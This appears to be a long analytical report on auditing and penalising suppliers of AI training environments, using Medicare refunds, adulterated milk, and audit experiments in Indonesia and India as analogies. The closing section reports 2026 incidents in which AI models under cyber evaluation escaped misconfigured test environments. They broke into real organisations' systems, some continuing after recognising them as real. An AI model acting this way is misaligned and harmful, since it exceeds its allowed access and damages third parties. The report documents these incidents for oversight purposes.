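A refund based on the point estimate can be too high or too low by chance. If 20 per cent of a supplier's tasks are defective, it owes the buyer $200,000. But a sample of 20 tasks has about a one-in-five chance of containing six or more defective ones, which would raise the refund to at least $300,000, and about the same chance of containing two or fewer, which would reduce it to at most $100,000.

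When the buyer demands only the lower limit, it bears most of the sampling error, because the demand will exceed the true amount no more than about one time in ten. CMS describes this as a conservative method that works to the provider's financial advantage. Fallon Health Weinberg, a health plan, does the same when it recovers money from its providers. This seems a fair way to divide the risk, since the buyer chooses the sample size and generally recovers less if the sample is small.

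A confidence limit allows only for an unlucky sample, not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers recognise 70 per cent of defects but wrongly condemn 10 per cent of sound tasks. A careful supplier with 3 per cent defects would then appear to have about 12 per cent, and would owe about $118,000 on average if the refund were based on the point estimate. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the reviewers' errors.

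Health-care providers complain about both kinds of error. RACmonitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual* argues that some extrapolated demands are large enough to bankrupt a provider, and that statisticians who examine the auditors' work for the defence are almost always horrified by it. Those statisticians work for one side, so they aren't a neutral sample. But CMS's rules do make a demand difficult to challenge, because a provider has to prove an actual error that affected the amount, not just that the auditor broke CMS's instructions.

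Commentators disagreed about whether the revision that took effect in January 2019 helped providers. Morgan Lewis' *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) welcomed the greater opportunity for providers to test an auditor's method, while RACmonitor's *New Medicare Program Integrity Manual Favors Auditors, Not Providers* called the revision another setback for providers.

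### Why repayment alone may not deter carelessness

Under a refund, the supplier repays the price of the defective tasks and keeps the rest. In the contract used earlier, careless work saves $300,000 and raises the defect rate from 3 to 30 per cent. Even if reviewers recognised every defect, the careless supplier would repay $300,000 on average and the careful one $30,000. Carelessness would therefore add $270,000 in refunds but still be $30,000 more profitable.

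The careless supplier keeps considerably more money when reviewers recognise only 70 per cent of defects. The next table gives average repayments when the buyer audits 20 of the 1,000 tasks.

| Refund rule | Careless supplier repays | Careful supplier repays | Gain left from carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks in the sample only | $4,000 | $400 | $296,000 |
| Point estimate | $210,000 | $21,000 | $111,000 |
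| Lower limit | $102,000 | $3,000 | $201,000 |

In general, an extrapolated refund removes the supplier's gain only if the saving per task is no more than the price of the task times the increase in the defect rate times the chance that a defect is recognised. Expensive tasks on which suppliers can save little meet this condition easily, but cheap tasks that require a lot of skilled labour may not.

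The buyer could change the result by including its wasted computing costs in the refund. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 for training on a task, each defect would cost the supplier $3,400. The careless supplier would then repay about $643,000 more than the careful one at the point estimate, or $336,000 more at the lower limit. Either difference would make care worthwhile. But the supplier would have to agree to pay for indirect losses, which standard terms like Scale AI's exclude.

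Delay also reduces the value of a clawback. If a supplier can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, repaying $300,000 eight years later without interest costs it about $140,000 in present value. An eight-year delay is realistic in one part of Medicare, where CMS expected to issue the first findings on payments for 2018 by the end of 2026.

Traditional Medicare still makes many improper payments, which KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts at $34 billion in 2026, or 7.3 per cent of its payments. That figure includes payments with missing paperwork as well as fraud, and nobody knows how high it would be without audits, so it is weak evidence of whether audits deter improper billing.

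### The Medicare Advantage rule

The eight-year wait concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people on Medicare's behalf. The government pays an insurer more for enrollees with more serious diagnoses, and audits check whether medical records support those diagnoses. In February 2023 CMS issued a rule that it would audit a small sample of the enrollees under an insurer's contract and extrapolate the overpayment to everyone under that contract, according to Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 rule CMS RADV audits*.

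The insurers' main objection concerned an allowance called the fee-for-service adjuster. CMS bases its payments on unaudited diagnoses from traditional Medicare. Suppose an illness costs $1,000 a year to treat, but 10 per cent of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. Average spending per recorded diagnosis is then $900, so CMS pays insurers $900. An insurer with 100 recorded diagnoses, 90 of them real, receives $90,000 and spends $90,000. If an audit takes back $900 for each of the ten wrong diagnoses, the insurer has only $81,000 to cover the same costs.

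According to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025), CMS agreed in 2012 to subtract an adjuster for this reason. In 2018 it proposed dropping the adjuster, citing a study that found no effect on payments. Insurers identified flaws in the study, and CMS abandoned the study but still dropped the adjuster in the 2023 rule.

On 25 September 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated the rule. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025) explains that CMS's final reasons for dropping the adjuster were not a "logical outgrowth" of those it had published in 2018, so the public had no fair chance to comment on them. Health Management Associates' *Tending the Embers* points out that the judge did not hold that extrapolation or the removal of the adjuster was illegal in itself. CMS (2026) acknowledged in a January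 memo that the court had vacated parts of the rule.

The government appealed in November 2025, according to the docket in Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al*. Three appeal judges heard the case on 5 October 2026 and seemed hesitant to accept that CMS had followed the proper steps, Brewer (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*. The following month, CMS proposed the same policy again. It plans to extrapolate as standard practice starting with payment year 2018, again without the adjuster, according to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026). Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The vacated provisions are not in force, and their replacement is only a proposal. CMS expects to collect about $9 billion per payment year under the new plan, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit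 Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

The same disagreement could arise over training tasks. If both sides expect 3 per cent of tasks to be defective and have already lowered the price to reflect this, a refund for every defect charges the supplier twice for the expected ones. The contract should specify whether the refund covers all defects or only those above the expected share.

For payment year 2020, CMS draws 35 to 200 enrollees per contract, only from those its predictive models rank as most likely to have unsupported diagnoses, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. The error rate in such a sample can't be applied to all of the contract's enrollees. Similarly, if software flagged 100 of 1,000 tasks as suspicious and reviewers found 12 defective tasks in a random sample of 20 flagged ones, the buyer could claim for about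 60 defective tasks among the 100 flagged, but not for 600 among all 1,000.

### Adulterated milk and deferred payment

A practical problem with all clawbacks is that the supplier already has the money. A buyer that pays later avoids this problem and has more time to find defects that its inspectors missed.

In 2008 Chinese dairies sold infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics. China's health ministry counted about 294,000 affected infants, many with kidney stones, and linked six deaths to the formula. Some of the dairies' milk suppliers had diluted their milk with water. The dairies tested the milk for protein, but the usual test measured nitrogen and multiplied the result by about 6.4. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so a gram of it registers as more than four grams of protein. Replacing a quarter of a litre of milk with water removes about eight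 grams of protein, and two grams of melamine would hide that loss.

The milk passed inspection because the sellers knew what the test measured, and the melamine became apparent only when infants fell ill.

In response to cases like these, *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration* (Babich and Tang, 2012) compares three ways of paying a supplier. Under inspection, the buyer pays immediately if the product passes. Under deferred payment, the buyer waits for a set period and pays only if customers have not discovered any adulteration. The third method combines the two. In the model, adulteration is cheaper for the supplier and the buyer can't see it, but customers may discover it later, and the buyer is liable for the harm. The buyer also can't realistically enforce a warranty or sue, as is often true of foreign suppliers.

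Babich and Tang found that deferred payment can completely deter adulteration but inspection can't, because a buyer who trusts its supplier is tempted to stop checking. Deferred payment avoids this problem because customers test the product by using it, even if the buyer doesn't inspect it. Babich and Tang also found that combining the two methods is unnecessary, because one of them alone always does at least as well.

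A simplified version of the calculation shows how long the buyer must wait. Let *c* be the cost of honest production and *a* the lower cost of adulterated production. Customers discover adulteration at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it remains hidden after time *T* is e^(−λT). If the price just covers honest production, including the supplier's cost of waiting, adulteration stops paying once

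c × e^(−λT) ≤ a, or T ≥ ln(c/a)/λ.

If careful work costs $600 a task and careless work costs $300, the chance that careless work escapes discovery has to fall to one half. To reach that point, the buyer must hold back payment for about nine weeks if discovery takes three months on average, or almost three years if it takes four years on average.

Delaying payment is expensive when the supplier pays more to borrow than the buyer. If a start-up borrows at 20 per cent a year and a large developer at 5 per cent, compensating the start-up costs the developer about $16 a task for the nine-week delay and about $309 for the three-year delay, which is more than half the cost of making the task.

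These figures help explain the four factors that determine whether deferred payment or inspection works better in Babich and Tang's model. Deferred payment works better when inspection is expensive for its accuracy, and when the buyer's liability is large, because inspection lets some adulterated goods through. It is also better when customers discover defects quickly relative to the gap in borrowing costs, and when adulteration saves the supplier little. Inspection is better when a cheap test is accurate, or when a defect could stay hidden for years.

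Rui and Lai (2015), in *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk*, extended the analysis by letting the buyer also decide how much to order and by allowing the rate at which defects are discovered to vary. They found that the buyer can do best by deferring either the whole payment or only part of it, depending on how strongly the supplier is tempted to cheat and how information about defects accumulates. Their model suits training environments, whose defects tend to come to light in bursts. Little may happen for weeks after delivery, and then a training run produces hundreds of thousands of rollouts in a few days.

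### Holdbacks released after a training run

A developer could pay part of the price on delivery and the rest after its first training run with the environment. That run is much more likely to reveal a rare loophole than the supplier's few trial rollouts. The developer produces the training rollouts anyway, so the extra work is mainly searching them.

How large the holdback must be depends on what triggers its loss. If the developer only refuses to pay for each task that proves defective, the holdback, like a refund, costs a careless supplier at most $270,000 more than a careful one, which is less than the $300,000 the supplier saves by being careless. The developer could instead keep the entire holdback if more than, say, 5 per cent of tasks prove defective. If a careless supplier would fail this test 95 per cent of the time and a careful one 1 per cent, the holdback would have to be about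 $319,000, or 32 per cent of the price, to offset the savings from carelessness. A 10 per cent holdback would be too small even if the developer discovered carelessness every time. An American court might also treat a forfeit that greatly exceeded the developer's loss as a penalty.

Holding back $319,000 for three months would cost a start-up about $16,000 if it borrows at 20 per cent. The contract also needs a final date for payment, because otherwise a developer could delay payment by delaying the run, and the supplier might never know.

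A more serious difference from the milk case is that in a training run, the developer discovers the defect, decides whether it counts and keeps the money if it does. In Babich and Tang's model, customers discover the adulteration, and they have no stake in whether the supplier gets paid.

The cause of a bad result can also be unclear. A model that is worse at spreadsheets after training might have learned from faulty tasks, but the developer might also have chosen poor training settings or mixed in bad tasks from another supplier. Anthropic accidentally trained on its model's written reasoning, a mistake that no environment supplier could have prevented. The most direct test would be to repeat the run without the suspected tasks. With the $500,000 of computing in Foody's example, this would cost more than the holdback, and one repetition might not settle the matter because training results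 vary by chance.

A fairer rule would judge individual tasks rather than the finished model. Both sides would keep an identical copy of what the supplier delivered. If the developer claimed that a grader rewarded cheating, it would submit the saved rollout, and a neutral reviewer would run the final answer through the grader in that copy. If the grader gave a wrong answer a high score, the task would be at fault, whatever else went wrong in training. If it gave a low score, the developer had probably changed something after delivery.

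Responsibility is harder to assign for faults that appear only when many agents work at once. The imitation sales database may have returned old records when it was busy because the supplier's software was faulty or because the developer overloaded it. The contract could settle this by stating how many simultaneous rollouts the environment must support. The supplier would be responsible for failures that occur with up to that many rollouts, and the developer for failures that occur with more.

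Babich and Tang's result that combining inspection with held-back payment is redundant may not apply to training tasks. Their supplier commits one kind of fraud, which either inspection or use can reveal, whereas training tasks fail in several ways. A training run is good at exposing loopholes, while blind solves by experts are better at exposing impossible tasks, so a developer might reasonably use both.

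### Withheld pay at Handshake AI

Disputes over withheld payment have already arisen between a data-labelling firm, Handshake AI, and its contractors. Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay* reported on five people who wrote or reviewed training material for OpenAI through Handshake. They said Handshake suspended their accounts without warning between December 2025 and January 2026. The company cited discrepancies in their credentials, tasks that took longer than its benchmarks, and work done outside the United States. Dozens of others described similar experiences on Reddit, and two contractors have sued over unpaid wages.

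Handshake's support staff told one contractor, "This decision is final. There is no appeal process", in an email seen by Business Insider, which published *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming to commercial flying* (2026) a month later. Any work connected with the violation would go unpaid. Handshake declined to comment on the pay issues, so most of what is publicly known comes from the contractors, and some of the accusations against them may have been correct.

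Handshake's stated reasons have little to do with defects. Someone who works slowly or from another country may still write a good task. If the contract makes location a condition, a breach may justify ending the work, but it doesn't prove that finished tasks were worthless. On Handshake's large project for OpenAI, Handshake reviews contractors' material in two rounds and OpenAI reviews it in a third, so evidence about its quality should exist. OpenAI's code of conduct forbids suppliers from docking wages as discipline, though it is unclear whether this covers fees withheld from independent contractors.

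Standards can also change during a project. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on another platform says that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she then received no pay for tasks that ran over. A buyer could abuse a holdback in the same way if it could tighten the definition of a defect after delivery.

Suspected chatbot use is especially hard to judge fairly. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a 404 Media investigation into how reviewers look for it. The reviewers' guidelines call automatic detectors unreliable and recommend judging "the overall pattern, not one clue", with signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. They also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because workers who know the signs can hide them more easily. This is sensible, but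 it leaves an honest worker with no way to answer the accusation. An independent reviewer who saw the evidence in confidence could protect honest workers without revealing the signs.

### An appeal procedure for suppliers

Medicare's notice must explain why the auditor chose the provider, list the claims under review, describe how the sample will determine the refund and set out the provider's appeal rights. A provider that receives advance notice has 30 days to supply its records. It can then appeal through five levels, ending in federal court. If it files the first two appeals promptly, Medicare generally can't start collecting until the provider has lost both.

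Medicare's protections still have gaps. Under the November 2026 proposal, an insurer that couldn't obtain records could ask for a hardship exception, but Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) notes that the insurer couldn't appeal a refusal.

Environment suppliers need an appeal at least as much, because extrapolation magnifies every mistake. In the $1 million delivery with 20 audited tasks, one wrong verdict changes the refund by $50,000 if the refund is set at the point estimate. If it is set at the lower limit, overturning one of the six findings would reduce it from about $166,000 to $127,000. An independent expert could re-examine all six tasks for about $3,600, at $600 each.

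A workable procedure would select tasks before the audit by a random draw that the supplier could repeat to confirm that the buyer hadn't picked the worst ones. The buyer would then send the supplier each failed task with a rollout or test that reproduces the fault. The supplier would have a fixed time to reply, after which an expert acceptable to both sides would examine only the disputed tasks. Whoever was wrong about a task would pay for its examination. Until the expert decided, a third party could hold the disputed money, so that the buyer would gain nothing by prolonging the dispute and the supplier couldn't spend a refund it might owe.

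## Field experiments on random audits

The calculations so far assume that suppliers weigh the gain from carelessness against the chance and size of a penalty. In four field experiments, researchers worked with a company or public body to change how often somebody checked people's work, or who checked it, and measured how people and firms responded. The subjects were call-centre workers, village officials, and factories and their auditors. None of them made training environments, so the results apply to suppliers only by analogy.

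### Call-centre workers who could invent results

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested whether employees are "rational cheaters", who break the rules whenever the gain exceeds the likely cost. They studied telephone fundraisers who earned more when the people they called agreed to donate, which gave them a reason to report false pledges. The company could detect a false pledge by calling the supposed donor back. For the experiment, it varied the workers' risk by changing how often false pledges came to light.

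A significant fraction of the workers cheated more when monitoring weakened, as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes. Workers who felt that the company treated its staff unfairly were more likely to take advantage of weak monitoring.

These fundraisers most resemble the contractors who write tasks and rubrics for an environment supplier. A contractor can pass off a chatbot's rubric as expert work, much as a fundraiser can invent a pledge, and the supplier checks only some of what it receives. A supplier that fears penalties from its customers will probably monitor its contractors more closely. If contractors respond as the fundraisers did, closer monitoring will improve the work of some and make little difference to the rest, many of whom would have been honest anyway.

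The link with fair treatment suggests that harsh enforcement could backfire. Contractors who lose pay without an appeal, as some at Handshake AI say they did, might feel more entitled to cut corners on their next project. However, Nagin and colleagues did not vary how the company treated workers. Workers inclined to cheat may think worse of their employers to begin with. If so, better treatment would not make them honest.

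### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested a much larger change in the chance of an audit. His experiment covered 608 villages on the island of Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, and an elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by overstating quantities on receipts or charging the project for work that villagers had done for free.

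Government auditors normally examined about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken arranged for 283 villages to hear, after they had won their grants but before they started building, that they would definitely be audited. The other 325 kept the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit. He randomly assigned whole subdistricts, so that either all the study villages in a subdistrict expected an audit or none did. Otherwise, officials might have worried that auditors visiting a neighbouring village would visit theirs too.

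Olken measured theft as *missing spending*, the difference between what a village claimed to have spent on its road and what engineers estimated it had cost. After construction, the engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in each road and measured the layers of material. Other staff asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand always blows off the truck or sinks into the ground, so Olken also built four short test roads with measured amounts of material to learn how much normally disappears. Villagers knew nothing about the engineers' survey until it began.

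The share of road spending that was missing was 27.7 per cent in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit for certain, a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or almost a third. The standard error is 4.4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from almost nothing to about 17 points. Including smaller structures such as culverts and retaining walls raises the estimate to 9.1 points and makes it somewhat more certain. Comparing villages only within the same district and stage of the programme gives 4.8 points for the roads alone, which could be due to chance. Olken attributes this lower figure to the loss of data from groups in which every village, or none, expected an audit. He puts the overall effect at about eight points.

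The expectation of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a first visit. A buyer of environments wants this effect because it extends to work that no reviewer has examined.

Olken thinks that officials who expected an audit were probably replacing some theft with favours to their families. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of local officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. The average household had a 30 per cent chance of getting such work. Officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to do the job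 well.

Similarly, if reviewers check only whether graders score correctly, an environment supplier could save money on variety instead by selling the same spreadsheet exercise 50 times with different company names and figures. Every copy would pass the audit, but the model would learn little from the last 49. To prevent this, a contract could set a minimum standard for variety and let reviewers test it without warning.

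### Why a certain audit left a fifth of the money missing

About 20 per cent of spending still disappeared when officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most concerned paperwork. Half the villages had not kept the daily expense ledger correctly, 38 per cent had broken purchasing rules and 17 per cent lacked receipts. There was hardly ever enough evidence to prosecute anyone, and prosecutions of village officials were rare anyway. Officials mainly risked embarrassment at a public meeting, an order to return the money, and the loss of future grants.

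Missing spending was 5.5 percentage points lower in villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' paperwork checklist. The paperwork could give auditors reason to suspect theft, but it seldom proved it. The auditors' scores for the road itself did not predict how much money was missing.

Missing spending fell furthest, to an estimated 6 per cent, in villages whose head faced re-election within two years. Olken could not assign elections at random, so these villages may have differed in other ways. But the result fits his suggestion that audits work better when exposure has serious consequences.

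Buyers of environments can often get better evidence than the auditors in Java, such as a wrong solution that passes the grader. A missing record of a blind solve is weaker evidence, like a missing receipt, because the supplier may have skipped the work or just lost the file. A contract could require the supplier to keep these records and set a modest charge for each one missing, whatever the reason.

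The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468, so they paid for themselves even with weak punishments. Fewer audits might have been better value. Olken points out that costs rise in proportion to the number of audits while the benefits may level off, and he cites Nagin and colleagues, who found diminishing returns from monitoring the call-centre workers. A 25 or 50 per cent chance of an audit might therefore achieve most of the benefit, but Olken tested only 4 and 100 per cent, so we can only guess at the effect of rates in between.

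He also gave some villages anonymous comment forms on which residents could report problems with the road. Missing spending fell by an estimated 5 to 9 percentage points where schools sent the forms home with pupils, though some of these estimates could be due to chance. The forms had no measurable effect where neighbourhood heads linked to the village government handed them out. These heads seem to have given them mostly to people who already approved of the project.

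### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audit

A similar conflict of interest had corrupted environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules for auditors look strict. Each four-person team must have specified qualifications and be recertified every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its licence.

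Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. They often reported pollution just under the legal limit, where it would attract little attention.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 factories subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a two-year trial, which changed four things:

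- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

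Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new arrangement reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements in the same year reported more truthfully at the factories in the trial, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. Factories running their filters only for the visits, which auditors arranged in advance, would not explain this later drop. The dirtiest factories reduced their emissions most. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

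Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Evidence not based on random assignment suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the repeated readings, a factory could still bribe an assigned auditor. If factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A fee below the cost of the work would encourage auditors to invent readings. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories and auditors might have found ways around the changes.

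### Independent audits of environment suppliers

An environment supplier's own tests before delivery are useful, as is a report from an outside reviewer the supplier chose, but a buyer shouldn't count either as an audit. The experience in Gujarat suggests that a developer that requires an outside inspection after a failed delivery, as carmakers do, should choose the reviewer and set the fee, even if the supplier pays. The developer could collect the money from suppliers into a common fund and use it to pay reviewers assigned at random from an approved list.

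The reviewer's fee has to cover the cost of a proper review. If examining a task properly costs $600, reviewing 80 tasks costs $48,000. Factories in Gujarat paid about 60 per cent of the cost of a proper audit, which here would be about $29,000. A reviewer who offers that price is probably not solving the tasks.

Checking the reviewers would add modestly to the cost. Suppose a reviewer passes ten defective tasks among the 80 without properly looking at them. A second reviewer who re-examined 16 of the 80 (20 per cent), chosen at random, would have about a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. This second review would cost $9,600, and it would make the threat of losing work credible enough that the first reviewer would take more care.

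Two competent laboratories should get similar pollution readings from the same chimney, but two lawyers reviewing a legal memo task may honestly disagree about its rubric. If pay depended on agreement, reviewers might guess what their colleagues would think. A fairer scheme would count only demonstrable mistakes, such as approving a grader that gives full marks to a blank answer.

Reviewers whom the developer selects may also have the opposite incentive. Because the developer collects a refund for each defect, a reviewer who wants more work might report too many. The developer should therefore pay reviewers for accuracy rather than the number of defects they find, and treat wrongly rejecting a task as seriously as missing a defect.

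### Why doubling inspections in Gujarat did little

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to factories. In a trial alongside the audit reform, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of these inspections for one group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Those factories' compliance improved only slightly.

In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that factories in the trial's treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, whose emissions were around five times the limit.

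The regulator's severe penalties fell mostly on those extreme polluters. Random inspections usually reached factories that were clean or only moderately over the limit, where a citation had few consequences. As a result, according to Duflo and colleagues (2014), the average inspection in the trial group cost a factory only about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues modeled these decisions and used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. In their simulations, targeted inspections by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, because they did not directly compare the two policies in the field. They also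 found that the regulator knew little about how much individual factories polluted, so better monitoring would have helped it further.

The regulator's options ranged from warning letters to cutting off a factory's electricity. In a presentation, Pande and Ryan (2023), two of the researchers, said India's environmental enforcement relied on large, infrequent penalties, and called it costly and inefficient at getting factories to pollute less. A penalty that can close a factory is hard to use against a moderate offender. A buyer whose only serious sanction was to drop a supplier would have the same difficulty, and might overlook a 10 per cent defect rate because it needed the next delivery. Charges that rise with the number of defects avoid this problem.

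The experiment tested which factories to inspect, not how to sample within them, so it is no argument against drawing tasks at random from a delivery. It does suggest that a buyer should not divide its reviewers' time equally among suppliers. Suppose a buyer can examine 200 tasks from ten suppliers, nine with a defect rate of 3 per cent and one with a rate of 30 per cent. If its reviewers recognise every defect, they will find about 11 on average by examining 20 tasks from each supplier, and about 36 by examining ten from each of the nine good suppliers and 110 from the bad one.

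The developer has to know whom to suspect, but it has more information than the regulator in Gujarat. It can run automatic checks on every task and search its training rollouts for signs of cheating. It can also use each supplier's past record, as the factory switching rules do. The developer still needs some random checks of every supplier, because a supplier that learned what arouses suspicion could otherwise avoid those signs and expect no audit. Extrapolated refunds also need a random sample, so the developer should keep the random and targeted results separate.

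### Certainty and severity of punishment

Research on crime gives reason to doubt Becker's condition, which implies that a buyer can halve the chance of detection without weakening deterrence if it also doubles the penalty. Daniel Nagin, who also led the call-centre study, reviewed that research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

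This conclusion probably applies less strongly to firms. Someone who commits a burglary on impulse may not know the likely sentence, and the difference between ten and twelve years in prison may seem remote. A supplier signs a contract that states the penalty, can ask a lawyer about it, and decides on quality over weeks or months. It can easily compare a charge of $368,000 next quarter with a saving of $300,000.

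The audit reform in Gujarat gives some support to this view, since the factories that faced the harshest penalties reduced their pollution most. But they did so only after the auditors' reports became more truthful. The auditors were firms too, and the risk of losing their licences had not kept them honest when nobody repeated their readings. Severe penalties seem to influence firms only if the firms believe they will be caught.

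Very small suppliers and the individual contractors who write the tasks may behave more like the people in Nagin's review. The founder of a nine-person company, for example, may be overconfident about its work or too busy to think about a 1 per cent chance of ruin.

None of the four experiments randomly varied the size of a penalty while holding the chance of detection constant, so they do not test Becker's trade-off directly. Olken's comparison of villages with and without upcoming elections comes closest, and it suggests that severity matters when an audit is certain. It gives no information about the effect of severe penalties when audits are rare.

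### Auditing 1 to 5 per cent of tasks

A developer with an audit rate of 4 per cent could examine 4 per cent of the tasks in every delivery, or it could audit one delivery in 25 and ignore the others. Under the second policy, each delivery would face a chance of audit similar to the ordinary one in Java, where more than a quarter of spending went missing.

For the invented contract of 1,000 tasks, auditing one delivery in 25 would require a penalty 25 times as large, so a careless supplier would have to lose about $9.2 million on a $1 million contract instead of $368,000. Few suppliers could pay that, and an American court would be unlikely to enforce it. Olken's results don't prove that such a penalty would fail, because the Indonesian officials faced only weak punishments. But together with Nagin's review, they give little reason to rely on it.

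If the developer examines a few tasks from every delivery, the supplier knows that its work will always be reviewed, just as officials knew an audit was coming in the villages where one was certain. In the invented contract, examining 2 per cent of the tasks makes the careless supplier pay the penalty 82 per cent of the time. If the developer examines 5 per cent, or 50 tasks, and five defects trigger the penalty, the careless supplier pays 99 per cent of the time and a careful one only 0.4 per cent. The necessary penalty also falls to about $305,000. For large deliveries with widespread defects, examining 1 to 5 per cent of the tasks can make punishment quite certain.

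The same audit rate is much less effective for small orders and rare defects. If a supplier has tampered with five tasks in an order of 1,000, a developer that examines even 5 per cent of the order has less than a one-in-four chance of drawing any of the five.

In Java, audits that were certain to happen but had weak consequences reduced missing spending by almost a third. The Gujarat reform eliminated about four-fifths of false readings by changing who hired, paid and checked the auditors. A contract with clear evidence and automatic refunds should probably do better than the audits in Java, but nobody has published a test of this for training environments. The experiments also do not show how much carelessness audits would prevent.

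A large developer could run such a test itself. It could randomly assign each delivery an audit rate of 1 or 5 per cent of tasks and tell the supplier the rate before work began. After those audits, separate reviewers would examine another 20 tasks from every delivery, without penalties, to measure the defect rate under each policy. With 30 deliveries in each group, this would take 1,200 extra examinations and cost about $720,000 at $600 each. That would be enough to distinguish a 10 per cent defect rate from a 5 per cent one, unless defects were heavily concentrated in a few deliveries.

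## The misconfigured Irregular test environment of 2026

Checking a few tasks from every delivery works well when many separate tasks have faults, but badly when the fault is in the environment the tasks share and does visible damage only once in thousands of runs. In 2026 at least four AI developers had this problem with the same supplier.

Irregular, an Israeli security company, tests how well unreleased models can hack. It builds imitation company networks in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Because these environments only evaluate the model, a faulty one doesn't teach it bad habits the way a faulty training environment can. But the contract problem is the same, since the developer relies on an environment that an outside firm built, and a defect may be discovered only after thousands of runs that nobody has read closely.

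The models were told they had no internet access, but some of the tests were online. In a handful of runs, models left the imitation network and entered the systems of real organisations by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Some stopped once they recognised that the systems were real, and others carried on.

### How each developer found out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, using a previously unknown software flaw, had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident was separate from Irregular's tests, but news of it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff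 had found three incidents across six runs, four of which had hit the same organisation. All six runs had involved Irregular's environments, and Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

The other three developers learned of their incidents from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Meta confirmed to Maundrill (2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*) that Irregular had also told it about its incident. Google's three incidents became public last (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

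| Developer | When the runs took place | How it learned | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January (one run); April or later (six runs) | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July; September for the January run |
| OpenAI | Not public | Notice from Irregular on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not public | Notice from Irregular, date not public | Early August |
| Google | May | Notice from Irregular in late July | 18 September |

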